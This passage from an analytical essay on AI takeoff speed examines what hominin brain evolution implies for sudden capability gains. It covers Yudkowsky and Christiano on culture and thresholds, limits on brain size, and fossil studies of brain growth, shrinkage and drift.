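The post considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important. Selection may not have directly favoured cultural skills in less intelligent species (45 percent). These skills may be of little use without human levels of memory, abstraction and social ability (40 percent). Or they may be too complex for such species to acquire (15 percent). Only the first fits Christiano's argument well. If either of the others is the most important, progress could be sudden even under steady selection, because culture would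 become useful or possible only after other abilities had developed. The probabilities are guesses, and much of the argument depends on a question about chimpanzees that nobody has answered.

Shah and the post's author disagree about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expects the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than our ancestors did. The post's author leans slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one.

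In written comments on Christiano's essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that progress towards general intelligence should look somewhat different when somebody is aiming for it. But he thinks we can still learn something about minds from the human case. Selection favoured brains that were good at chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other hominins, and the same brains could later build nuclear plants. Evolution adds genes slowly, so whatever it was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape must have been enough to open up many new subjects at once.

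I find this a convincing argument that a small change can produce broad ability. It is weaker as an argument about culture, because the small change might have been better copying, which lets people take up new subjects by learning what others know about them.

Yudkowsky also calls Christiano's position an argument from ignorance, because Christiano dismisses the human example and then assumes that AI will improve smoothly. This criticism is fair against a confident forecast of smooth progress, but Christiano's narrower claim, that the chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence either way, doesn't depend on that assumption.

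His forecast for AI assumes that developers, unlike evolution, will select for usefulness all along. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that they probably won't do so consistently, and gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. One of its examples is the field's long neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

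### A threshold that a species crosses once

If humans pulled ahead because they became able to accumulate knowledge, a better brain might not bring another gain of the same kind, since that change can happen only once. Yudkowsky takes this argument seriously and gives several replies.

His first point is that culture and individual ability depend on each other. Chimpanzees with brain implants that passed skills directly between them would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. So dividing the credit between brains and culture may be like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. We can still ask how much larger the field would be if it were twice as long. Likewise, the question that matters for a better brain is how much it would add if culture stayed the same. The human example doesn't answer that, because brains and culture both grew.

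He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to start from nothing. If people could transfer whole skills perfectly and make thousands of copies of Einstein, they would accumulate knowledge far better. Humans might be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold.

But most of the benefit of passing on knowledge could come from the first 1 percent passed on. Suppose that a population's achievement equals its size multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on. A thousand people who pass on 1 percent then achieve 10 units, while a hundred million who pass on nothing achieve none. If the thousand pass on everything, they achieve 1,000 units, but a hundred million who pass on 1 percent achieve a million. Yudkowsky uses the same populations to show that perfect communication doesn't necessarily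 make up for a small population.

He replies with the example of the printing press, which improved communication long after people had begun to speak and write. If nearly all the benefit of communication came at the start, we would expect printing to have brought smaller gains than speech or writing did. The gains that followed it, including the Industrial Revolution, seem larger. But printing was only one of many changes in those centuries, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from it.

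The model of copying partly supports him. Once knowledge has begun to grow, raising the share that survives from 95 to 100 percent still makes knowledge double about six times as fast. But the share cannot rise above 100 percent. Any further acceleration must come from g, the rate at which people turn old knowledge into new, which depends at least partly on how good their brains are. A limit on the gains from communication would therefore not show how much a better brain could discover.

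### Whether people can already understand everything

Humans may also have crossed a threshold of generality. They can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, and nobody ever becomes more generally intelligent than that. The idea resembles the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory.

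Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication. Some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could imitate von Neumann's brain by following instructions one step at a time, but she still wouldn't understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

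There might also be nothing left that requires a more general mind. Humans seem able to understand all the future technologies we can imagine. This is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky notes, because we would have trouble imagining a technology we couldn't understand.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed important thresholds, but not that such a young species has already crossed all of them. Pope's comparison of the speeds of cultural and genetic change gives this some support. If culture changes much faster than genes, a species that becomes able to accumulate knowledge should build a civilization before its brain has had time to improve much further. But if cumulative culture began when Key dates it, hominins had about 600,000 years to improve before they began to farm, and their brains grew during that time. They may have been further past the threshold by then than Yudkowsky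 suggests.

### What better brains would add to the same culture

Neither of Yudkowsky's arguments from the fossils relies on the Moon landing, so crediting the landing to culture does not refute them. But culture could have raised the fitness return to intelligence, and both arguments are weaker if that return rose.

The remaining disagreement is over what now holds people back. Chollet thinks it is their environment. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, but who had only ordinary computers for their experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. The last 10,000 years show how much people can gain from a richer culture while their brains stay about the same, but there is no historical example of much better brains working with an unchanged culture.

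## The view that human brains reached a limit

Human brains stopped growing before anyone invented farming, and some people take this as a sign that intelligence had become very hard to improve. They argue that larger brains must have been both possible and useful, because selection enlarged hominin brains several times over. Ice Age parents still lost children to hunger, cold and disease, and cleverer parents might have saved some of them. Any available change to the brain that made people cleverer should therefore have spread if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. No such change spread, so more intelligence was probably unavailable or had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits, and engineers might run into the same difficulty.

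One weakness of this argument is that brain size stays the same by default in evolution. Once a species' brain reaches its best size, it stays that size until the food supply, the way of life or the brain's wiring changes. The end of growth shows that whatever drove it either stopped or was offset.

### Why people have not already evolved to be cleverer

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this kind of argument into a test for drugs and other treatments meant to improve healthy people. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? If nobody can answer, the treatment probably has a hidden drawback or doesn't work. They describe three kinds of good answer.

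The tradeoffs have changed since human brains evolved. A brain that needed more food was dangerous to a forager in a bad year, but it is not dangerous to someone with a reliable food supply. People also value things that do not increase their number of offspring. For example, many are glad to have contraceptives, though selection could hardly have produced a way for people to turn off their fertility at will.

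The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, although an engineer could. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) divides this answer into three cases, including changes that no organism could make and changes that evolution cannot reach because every small step toward them is harmful. Bacteria, for example, can make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into solid metal. The appendix may be an example of the second case. Before surgery existed, people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution may have been unable to shrink it away.

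The last case is lack of time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. (Bostrom and colleagues call the mutation recessive, but their figure fits one that helps everybody who carries it. A recessive mutation helps only people with two copies, and would take far longer.)

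Bostrom and Sandberg think brain growth that was slightly faster in the womb, or lasted slightly longer in infancy, would pass their test. Both would have been risky for foragers, but plentiful food and modern obstetrics have removed much of the risk. The 2021 version adds that our ancestors faced little selection for arithmetic or reading as such, so fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve both. This is close to Christiano's argument about chimpanzees and culture.

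So several things other than a limit on intelligence could explain why we are not cleverer. But they may not be the real reason, and the challenge only helps if we can find out why brains stopped where they did.

### Three explanations for the end of growth

Brains stop evolving to be larger when the drawbacks of another millilitre reduce the number of offspring as much as its benefits increase it. There are three possible explanations for how human brains reached that point, and they make different predictions. The drawbacks of a larger brain may have increased, extra ability may have stopped leading to more children, or extra brain tissue may have stopped adding much ability.

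| Explanation | Would a larger brain make people cleverer? | Would cleverer people have more surviving children? | What else we should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rose | Yes | Yes | Brains grow again after many generations of plentiful food and safe births |
| The fitness return on ability fell | Yes | Hardly | Brains shrink if their wiring becomes more efficient |
| The cognitive return on size fell | Hardly | Yes | People with very large brains are little cleverer than others |

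Only diminishing cognitive gains from larger brains could suggest that intelligence itself had become hard to improve. They would not be enough to show it, because better algorithms in the brain might still help when extra tissue adds little. One would also have to show that better algorithms had stopped helping.

More than one explanation could be true at once. Brains could have stopped growing because the drawbacks of a larger brain had increased somewhat and the benefits of another millilitre had decreased somewhat, even if neither change alone would have stopped the growth.

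### Feeding a large brain and giving birth to it

The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy. Bostrom and Sandberg write that the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 percent of a resting body's energy. A forager needs all of these organs, so a larger brain means finding more food or using less energy for something else that matters. Aiello and Wheeler hypothesize that hominins evolved a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain.

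Other animals also suggest that food affects brain size. Bats that hunt in open air need a lot of food but face fewer obstacles than bats that hunt among trees, and they have smaller brains relative to their bodies. This shows that selection can keep brains small when they need a lot of energy and bring little benefit, but not that food stopped human brains from growing.

Energy is especially scarce at the start of life. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain accounts for 60 percent of a newborn's metabolism, and the mother has to supply all of that energy. Her pelvis could also limit brain size. The "obstetrical dilemma" in anthropology is the idea that a pelvis suited to walking upright leaves little room for a baby's head. Bostrom and Sandberg think this lack of room severely restricted newborns' head size in the past.

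The limits set by the width of the mother's pelvis and by the food she can provide are hard to tell apart, because a baby with a larger brain needs both a wider passage and more food. Today a caesarean section can get around only the first limit, since the mother must still eat enough to feed a larger baby.

Yudkowsky doubts that human heads are already as large as birth allows, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. But the risk of death could rise gradually with head size, and selection would then act against larger heads even though most mothers survived.

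Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, also thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit the size of adult brains, because more of the brain's growth can happen after birth. He suggests that hominin brains already grew larger this way, more than tripling in size while hominins came to mature later and live about twice as long.

However, a longer childhood means that more children die before they can become parents. Suppose that 3 percent of children die each year. If a larger brain needs one more year to mature, 3 percent of the children who would have become parents die during that year. That loss would cancel the advantage of the fairly strong beneficial mutation in Yudkowsky's example. Bostrom and Sandberg note that delaying maturity is much safer now than it was for foragers, so this is another drawback that has shrunk.

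### How large a brain could work

Hofman thinks human brains have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but he does not think heat sets the limit. The brain produces about 15 watts of heat in a well-insulated space, and blood flow carries it away. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that the cortex almost always stays well below 43 to 44 °C, the temperature at which it suffers permanent damage. The brain would get that hot only if its fibres were about ten times thinner.

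Hofman cites a 1995 analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, which suggests that heat and metabolism would not stop a brain from working until it was at least ten times its present size. That estimate concerns whether blood vessels could supply and cool the brain. If the brain's 15 watts is a fifth of the body's energy use, the whole body uses 75 watts. With a brain ten times as large, it would use 210 watts, so a forager would have to find food for nearly three people. A brain could therefore need far more food than a hominin could find long before it was large enough to overheat.

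Hofman's own argument is about wiring. If U units all have separate connections to one another, they need

U × (U − 1)

connections, counting each direction separately. Ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains avoid most of this by connecting neurons mainly to their neighbours. By Hofman's estimate, each small module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps.

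Even with this economy, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. In monkeys, apes and humans, the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance fibres, rises roughly as the 1.24th power of brain volume, so doubling the brain multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter takes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset (a tiny monkey) and about 35 percent in humans. Hofman predicts that it would take up about half of a 3,000 ml brain. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain, and the thicker fibres that carry them faster take up more space.

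In Hofman's model, as the brain gets larger, the cortex and its wiring eventually leave no room for anything else. The rest of the brain reaches its greatest volume, 366 ml, when the whole brain is about 3,500 ml. Beyond that point the rest shrinks, and at about 8,750 ml nothing is left of it. Hofman takes 3,500 ml as the size at which a brain of this design can process the most, and puts people today at about two thirds of that maximum processing capacity.

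He also mentions two estimates by others. Cochrane and colleagues looked for the best balance between signal speed, the number of connections and neuron density. Prothero and Sundsten considered the openings through which fibres leave the folds of the cortex. Deeper folding creates more cortex, but beyond a certain size it narrows these openings.

| What limits the brain | Brain volume (ml) | Multiple of today's 1,330 ml |
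|---|---|---|
| Balance of speed, connections and density | about 2,700 | about 2 |
| Openings in the folds of the cortex | 2,800 | 2.1 |
| Room for the rest of the brain | about 3,500 | 2.6 |
| No room at all for the rest of the brain | about 8,750 | 6.6 |
| Heat and blood supply | at least 13,300 | at least 10 |

None of these limits is close to the size of a human brain, so none explains by itself why growth stopped where it did. But a peak in ability can affect growth well before a species reaches it, because the gains shrink as the brain approaches that size. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the human brain performs 20 to 30 percent below its best possible level, which it would reach at twice its volume. Doubling the brain would bring only 25 to 43 percent more processing, while raising its share of the body's energy from a fifth to a third. Few foragers could have met that demand.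 If the estimate is roughly right, shrinking gains in ability and high energy demands together could have stopped growth at half the size that would perform best.

These are extrapolations from existing primates to brains that no primate has ever had. Hofman assumes the brain would keep its present layout, though he allows that new structures or more specialized areas could appear. His peak also depends on the assumption that the volume of the rest of the brain indicates how well the whole brain works. This is plausible for the cerebellum, which has about four fifths of our neurons.

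People with large brains offer a more direct check, though only over a small range. Yudkowsky points out that a brain 25 percent larger than average cannot by itself produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. If brain sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, about one person in 160 does, or some 50 million people today. The absence of superintelligence among them counts against a large jump in ability just above the average size. It fits the view that the cognitive return on size alone had fallen, but it also fits the view that rising returns depended on longer childhoods or better wiring, which these people do not have.

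Hofman's argument depends on how fast nerve fibres carry signals and how much room they take up, so even if he is right about brains, he has not found a hardness limit. Bostrom and colleagues think evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips, even if they would have helped an animal to think. Machines have their own physical limits, but these do not depend on nerve fibres.

### Two lineages with the same brain size

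Neanderthals provide the best evidence for some kind of limit on brain size. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, treat *Homo heidelbergensis* as the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, though other family trees are possible. The mean cranial capacity of *H. heidelbergensis* was 1,227 ml. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) gives means of 1,459 ml for later Neanderthals and 1,458 ml for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the Ice Age. On this family tree, the two lineages separately added about 230 ml and reached almost the same mean, which would be a strange coincidence if nothing limited both.

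The match is less exact than it looks. The Neanderthal figure comes from 14 skulls with a standard deviation of 182 ml, so the 95 percent margin of error is

2.16 × 182 / √14 ≈ 105 ml

Tattersall reports a mean of 1,567 ml for ten skulls of "Classic" and late eastern Neanderthals, over 100 ml more, so the two species could have differed by that much. Both also lived as foragers who made stone tools and hunted large animals, so a brain of the same size could have been worth the energy it used in each. Similar brain sizes could therefore result from a shared way of life instead of a shared physical limit.

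Neanderthals are also evidence against a limit at today's brain size. Their brains and those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens* were about a tenth larger than ours, so hominins could clearly get enough food to support larger brains and give birth to the babies who grew them. Yudkowsky concludes that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent times.

Estimates of when growth ended differ. *Human brains have shrunk* finds no trend in *Homo sapiens* from 300,000 years ago to the end of the Ice Age, but in Gingerich's series, which combines several species, brains kept growing until almost the end of the Ice Age. The difference matters because evolution is slow. At Gingerich's long-term rate, brains would grow by about 14 percent in 300,000 years, so the absence of any growth over that period would be a real change. In 10,000 years they would grow by less than half a percent, or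 about 6 ml, which no collection of skulls could detect, so a pause that short would need no explanation.

Hubbe and Harvati tested which of six patterns of evolution best fits the size and shape of 87 skulls from the genus *Homo*. In both the *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthal lineages, braincase size best fit a form of stasis, in which a trait varies around a stable average, as one would expect if selection kept brains near a best size. But the analysis had only six groups of skulls for the *Homo sapiens* lineage and five for the Neanderthal one. When Hubbe and Harvati pooled the Neanderthals or left out early *Homo*, the best models for the Neanderthal lineage became selection towards an optimum and short bursts of change. We can't tell from any of these models whether food, births, wiring or the usefulness of intelligence determined the best size.

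### Whether brains have shrunk

In 2021, DeSilva and colleagues proposed that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They analysed 987 skulls, the oldest from an ape that lived almost ten million years ago, and looked for dates when the trend in brain size changed. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, so the benefits of a large brain to each individual no longer outweighed its disadvantages. They compared this with ants, whose brains grew in some species and shrank in others as their societies became more complex.

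Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the analysis lumped together skulls from all over the world. Farming and complex societies began at different times in different places, so any shrinkage they caused should have too. Villmoare and Grabowski also objected that of the 987 skulls, only 23 were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, while 578 were in the most recent category, dated to 100 years ago. When they removed the other species and averaged brain sizes within each century, they found no significant change near 3,000 years ago. They concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

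DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that averaging by century gives a century with one skull as much weight as one with hundreds, so one unusual skull can hide a trend. They also corrected their data, added skulls from the disputed period and replaced a problematic museum collection. Skulls from the last 3,000 years were still smaller than older ones, by 117 or 159 ml depending on the estimate used for people today. Nineteen earlier studies had reported an average decrease of 8.5 percent.

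Much of the dispute depends on how large brains are now. Villmoare and Grabowski wrote that published averages for living people range from about 1,340 to 1,460 ml. If the true figure were 1,460 ml, brains would not have shrunk. According to the reply, the papers they cited give averages between 1,308 and 1,392 ml, which are 4.5 to 10 percent below the Ice Age figure of 1,458 ml. A biased sample could account for some of this difference, for instance if more of the fossil skulls came from men than from women.

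Brains are probably smaller than they were in the Ice Age, but it is much less certain that they shrank 3,000 years ago. The reply simply compared older skulls with younger ones, which would also show a difference if brains had shrunk 8,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski were right that 23 skulls are too few to date the change, but with so few skulls, their failure to find a change is also weak evidence that brain size stayed the same.

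A physical limit could have stopped brains from growing, but it could not have made them shrink. If they did shrink, either the best brain size must have fallen or brain size must have changed along with some other trait. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that individual ability came to matter less for survival and reproduction. Tattersall thinks symbolic thought allowed people to do more with less brain tissue. Farming could also have made a large brain harder to sustain, if farmers ate worse than foragers.

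Changes in body size could also be part of the explanation. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* argues that hominin brains may have grown mainly because bodies grew, which would mean that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. Body growth cannot explain most of the increase, since hominin brains went from about twice to over five times the size expected for their bodies. If people became smaller, that could explain part of a recent fall in brain size of several percent. The computer model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe also produces a decrease, but of only about 20 grams and some 180,000 years ago.

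Yudkowsky accepts that returns may have levelled off recently. In a footnote to the 2013 report, he calls it plausible that more efficient wiring has lately reduced the resources that brains need instead of making them larger, and that people could have kept their intelligence, or even gained some, while their brains shrank. But he recognizes that, if so, either extra ability must now improve fitness much less than it once did, or extra brain size must improve ability much less.

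This concession weakens his argument more than its place in a footnote suggests. His argument from brain growth covers the range from australopiths to Ice Age humans, but he allows that returns may have fallen at the upper end of that range, which is the most relevant part for what lies beyond human intelligence. Still, we could infer nothing about machines from a fall in the fitness return. A fall in the cognitive return on size would suggest that simply enlarging a human brain would improve cognition less than earlier enlargements did, but it would leave open how much a better design could achieve.

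### Room left for selection

If evolution had run out of ways to enlarge the brain, people should no longer differ in genes that affect its size. Guppies bred for larger brains developed them within a few generations, so at least one species still had plenty of this variation. People seem to have it too, since Shulman's figure for the genetic overlap between brain size and test scores only makes sense if both vary genetically.

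Cranial capacity in Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had a standard deviation of about 140 ml. If only the half of the population with larger brains had children, and heritability was again 0.4, the breeder's equation gives an average increase of about 45 ml in one generation. So a lack of heritable variation is probably not why brains stopped growing.

There could be as much room for ability to increase. In the earlier example of 1,000 places in the genome, let each copy of the helpful variant add one unit of ability instead of 1 ml of brain. The average person then has 1,000 units, and the standard deviation is

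√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22 units

Nearly everyone falls between 930 and 1,070 units, but a person with every helpful variant would have 2,000, about 45 standard deviations above the average. No such person would ever be born by chance, so in a species like this, the cleverest individual alive would be a poor guide to how clever its members could become.

The effects of real gene variants will not simply add up. Variants that help separately may do little together, and a combination that enlarged the brain enough would run into the wiring problems that Hofman describes. If Shulman is right that people differ mainly in how many slightly harmful mutations they carry, the ideal combination would produce a human brain without those mutations. That brain might be far better than any alive today, but it would still have the existing design, and it would not show how hard it is to find a better one.

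People still vary in ability, although the helpful gene variants would mostly have become universal if cleverer people had always had many more surviving children. Greater ability may have done little to increase the number of surviving children, or new harmful mutations may arise as fast as selection removes old ones. Some variants may also help in one way and harm in another. Bostrom and colleagues cite the ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene, which increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the incidence of diarrhoea in childhood. For a forager, surviving childhood mattered far more than a clear mind in old age. A variant that improved thinking but made infections slightly more dangerous could have stayed rare for the same reason, even if most people today would accept that trade-off.

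## Was there selection for larger brains, and did it grow stronger?

Much of the disagreement between these views is about three questions. Did selection favour larger brains, or did brains grow along with something else that it favoured? Does the record mislead us because only a species that became intelligent can look back at it? And do the limits on brains, or on evolution, also apply to machines? Skulls can help answer only the first. They show roughly how much selection the growth required, and how likely it was without any. They may also show whether selection on brains grew stronger, which matters for Yudkowsky's argument because stronger selection could have hidden falling returns.

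### How little selection the growth required

Suppose that brains tripled in three million years, that a generation lasted 25 years, and that the standard deviation of brain size was always 10 percent of the average. Tripling is then an increase of about 11 standard deviations (ln 3 / 0.1), and it took 120,000 generations. The average rate was

11 / 120,000 ≈ 0.0001 standard deviations per generation

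which is close to the long-term rate that Gingerich found. If heritability was 0.5, the breeder's equation requires parents to exceed the average by only about 0.0002 standard deviations. Selection would have been this weak if, in each generation, the one person in 23,000 with the smallest brain had no children and everybody else had the same number.

Brain growth was uneven, but this makes little difference. If it all happened in Gingerich's two periods, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate in those periods was two and a half times as high as the average. One person in 8,500 would then have had to go without children.

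Some anthropologists have nevertheless suspected that hominin brains grew too fast for ordinary evolution. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, tested this by measuring the strength of selection as the percentage change in fitness when brain size changes by 1 percent. Over intervals of 40,000 generations, they estimated a strength of 0.01, so a hominin with a 10 percent larger brain would have had 0.1 percent more offspring. With their figure for genetic variation, the example above gives about a tenth of that. In wild animals and plants, the average strength for body mass and similar traits is around 0.3. Biologists would probably fail to detect selection as weak as 0.01 in a living population.

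The figure over single generations is much higher, at 1.67. That is strong selection, but within the range biologists have observed in the wild. Most of it cancelled out because brain size rose and fell. Roseman and Auerbach conclude that the growth was fast but "not at all out of the ordinary".

Roseman and Auerbach also checked whether hominin brains were unusually variable, which might have let them evolve faster under the same selection. Antón and Kuzawa had suggested that the wide range of brain sizes in *Homo erectus* might reflect a strong effect of childhood conditions on the brain. But fossils from different continents and times will vary more than people from one place, even if no single population was unusual. When Roseman and Auerbach compared hominins with 48 primate species, neither *Homo erectus* nor *Homo sapiens* was unusually variable.

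### Whether chance could have been enough

If such weak selection was enough, perhaps none was necessary, and brains grew by drift. The biologist Russell Lande worked out how far drift can take a trait. If many separate populations started with the same average and drifted for t generations, the variance between their averages would be

h²σ²t / N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait within a population, and N is the effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that drifts equally fast. With h² = 0.5, N = 10,000 and 120,000 generations, the variance is 6σ². The typical distance from the starting point is therefore √6, or about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with the 11 that hominin brains moved.

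| Effective population size | Typical drift (standard deviations) | Chance of growing by 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1 in 13 |
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 1 in 45 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 1 in 280,000 |

Drift alone is a poor explanation unless our ancestors bred in very small numbers for millions of years. Roseman and Auerbach did a similar calculation with a population of 5,000 and 74,000 generations. The observed growth was 3.4 times what drift would typically produce, and drift alone had about a 1 in 2,200 chance of producing that much. In a second version, a steady supply of new mutations made drift faster, which raised the chance to about 1 in 50.

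A chance of 1 in 50 is too large to exclude drift, especially since people chose to study brain size because it had changed so much. If we looked at 50 traits that were only drifting, we would expect about one to change this much. But in Gingerich's analysis, brain size changed significantly less than a random process would predict during the two long pauses, and significantly more during the two periods of growth. Something apparently held brains near one size for most of the last three million years, which drift cannot do.

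Roseman and Auerbach think selection was involved, but they doubt that it always pulled brains towards one distant ideal size. They favour an earlier proposal by Du and colleagues that the best brain size kept changing and hominins followed it. They also reject the idea that brains grew merely because bodies did. Grabowski's work suggests instead that selection on brains made bodies larger.

### Growth within species

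The average brain size of all hominins could have risen without any species changing, if small-brained species died out more often than large-brained ones. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, Gould and Eldredge explained the human trend this way. On their account, selection between individuals would not have produced the trend, and we could infer little about the strength of that selection from how fast average brain size rose.

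Puschel and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting each skull's date into the average date of its species and the number of years the skull fell before or after that average. For example, if a species has an average date of one million years ago, a skull from 900,000 years ago is 100,000 years late. If late skulls are larger than early ones of the same species, brains grew within species. If species with later average dates have larger brains, but late skulls are no larger than early ones of the same species, the change happened between species.

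The team used 285 skulls from 21 species. Many of the dates, some of the species labels and much of the family tree are uncertain, so the researchers made 1,000 versions of the data. In each version, they chose each skull's date at random from its possible range and assigned disputed skulls at random to one of the species that experts had proposed. They paired each version with a different possible family tree, and accepted a result only if it was statistically significant in at least 95 percent of the 1,000 analyses.

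Brains grew within species. Once Puschel and colleagues had allowed for this and for body mass, later species did not have significantly larger brains than earlier ones, and the number of times a lineage had split did not help predict brain size. Species with heavier bodies had larger brains, but heavier individuals within a species did not. The team thinks growth within each species carried over to the next because new species also tended to have larger bodies.

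Brains also grew faster in later species. They hardly grew in *Australopithecus africanus*, grew much more in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and grew most in Neanderthals. The correlation between how recent a species was and how fast its brain grew is 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals. The team used the logarithm of brain size, so this is a speed-up in percentage terms and not just a result of larger brains adding more millilitres. Puschel and colleagues conclude that selection for larger brains differed in strength between species and periods. They consider the acceleration consistent with a feedback loop between brains and social life, technology, culture or language.

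One obvious weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate. For each of these, the team drew a value at random from the range known for the species, taking account of date and region where there were enough fossils. The result was the same when they filled the gaps another way, left out *Sahelanthropus*, which may not be a hominin, or merged species that some experts do not separate.

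The acceleration is less certain. Both sides of the dispute about recent shrinkage found no upward trend in our species over 300,000 years, which conflicts with the finding of fast growth in *Homo sapiens*. Rates of evolution also usually look higher over shorter periods, because reversals have had less time to cancel earlier changes. Neanderthals lasted for a few hundred thousand years and some earlier species for about a million, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from this difference in duration.

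### A random walk in the shape of the skull

Hubbe and Harvati seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 87 skulls, 63 of them fossils, in eight groups from early *Homo* to people today. They recorded the positions of 21 points on the outer surface of each braincase, removed the differences in size, and found the main ways the shapes varied. Along the most important axis of variation in the *Homo sapiens* lineage, braincases became taller and wider over time.

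Hubbe and Harvati scored each of their six patterns of evolution by how probable it made the observed skulls, with a penalty for every number that they had to adjust to fit the data. The penalty is necessary because a more flexible model can fit almost anything. For small samples, the usual formula is

penalty = 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

where k is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of groups. Each two points of penalty divide a model's support by e, or about 2.7. The table shows what this means for the six groups in the *Homo sapiens* lineage. The last column gives the share of the total support that each pattern received for the main axis of shape.

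| Pattern | Adjustable numbers | Penalty | Share of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict stasis: one fixed best shape | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Stasis: variation around a fixed best shape | 2 | 8 | 0.003 |
| Unbiased random walk: steps in no preferred direction | 2 | 8 | 0.961 |
| Directional trend: steps that tend to go one way | 3 | 18 | 0.036 |
| Selection towards a best shape | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| A burst of change between two periods of stasis | 4 | 48 | 0 |

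After a penalty for complexity, the random walk was favored over the directional trend by about 27 to 1. The directional trend's penalty was ten points larger, which lowered its odds by a factor of about 150, so it must have fitted the skulls between five and six times better before the penalty. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that it fits better if one ignores complexity. Their result means that six groups are too few to justify the extra assumption of a trend, but it doesn't show that there was no trend.

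The last two patterns had almost no chance, because they start with a handicap of nearly 500 million to 1 against the random walk. For the five groups in the Neanderthal lineage, the formula divides by zero and the penalty becomes infinite. With only four groups, n − k − 1 is −1, so the penalty turns into a bonus of 32 points. If Hubbe and Harvati used the same formula after removing or merging groups in that lineage, this may explain why these two patterns then came out best. Hubbe and Harvati say they may lack the data to test such complex patterns.

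For braincase size in the *Homo sapiens* lineage, stasis received 0.835 of the support, the random walk 0.163, and the directional trend 0.001. Stasis and the random walk have the same penalty, so stasis fit about five times better. This is surprising because the lineage's brain more than doubled in volume. One reason may be that the researchers measured size as a length, and a braincase that doubles in volume becomes only 26 percent longer, wider and taller. Their measurements also included bony features such as the brow ridge, which shrank in our lineage. In their data, size increased up to *Homo heidelbergensis* and then decreased, so a steady upward trend would fit badly.

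According to the University of Tübingen's press release *Larger brain, smaller face*, the study provides no evidence that natural selection was insignificant in human evolution. The release is more accurate than the university's news item about the study, *Exploring the evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction* (2026), which reports that natural selection cannot explain the trends.

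The same kind of scoring can also favour a trend. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of how hominin brain size evolved relative to body size. The model with both a direction and acceleration had the most support, about 80 times as much as a steady random process. But it had only about twice as much support as an accelerating process with no preferred direction, so the evidence that change sped up was much stronger than the evidence that it had a direction.

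### Why the studies disagree

Puschel's team studied brain volume in 285 individuals, while Hubbe and Harvati studied the outer shape and size of skulls and tested the averages of a few groups. A trend within a species can show up clearly in dozens of individuals but disappear when a study averages them into one value.

The two teams reach different conclusions, but both reject a constant pressure towards larger brains. Hubbe and Harvati reject a directional model in which the same tendency operates from early *Homo* to the present. Puschel and colleagues find that the pace differed between species.

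A random walk does not have to be drift, either. Lande's formula ties the size of the steps to the size of the population. Hubbe and Harvati's model has no such tie, because it takes the size of the steps from the skulls, so the steps can be much larger than drift could produce. Selection can also produce a random walk if it keeps changing direction. Suppose that the climate or the food supply changes every 1,000 generations, and that selection then moves the average brain half a standard deviation up or down, with equal chances. After 120 such periods, the typical distance from the start is

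0.5 × √120 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations

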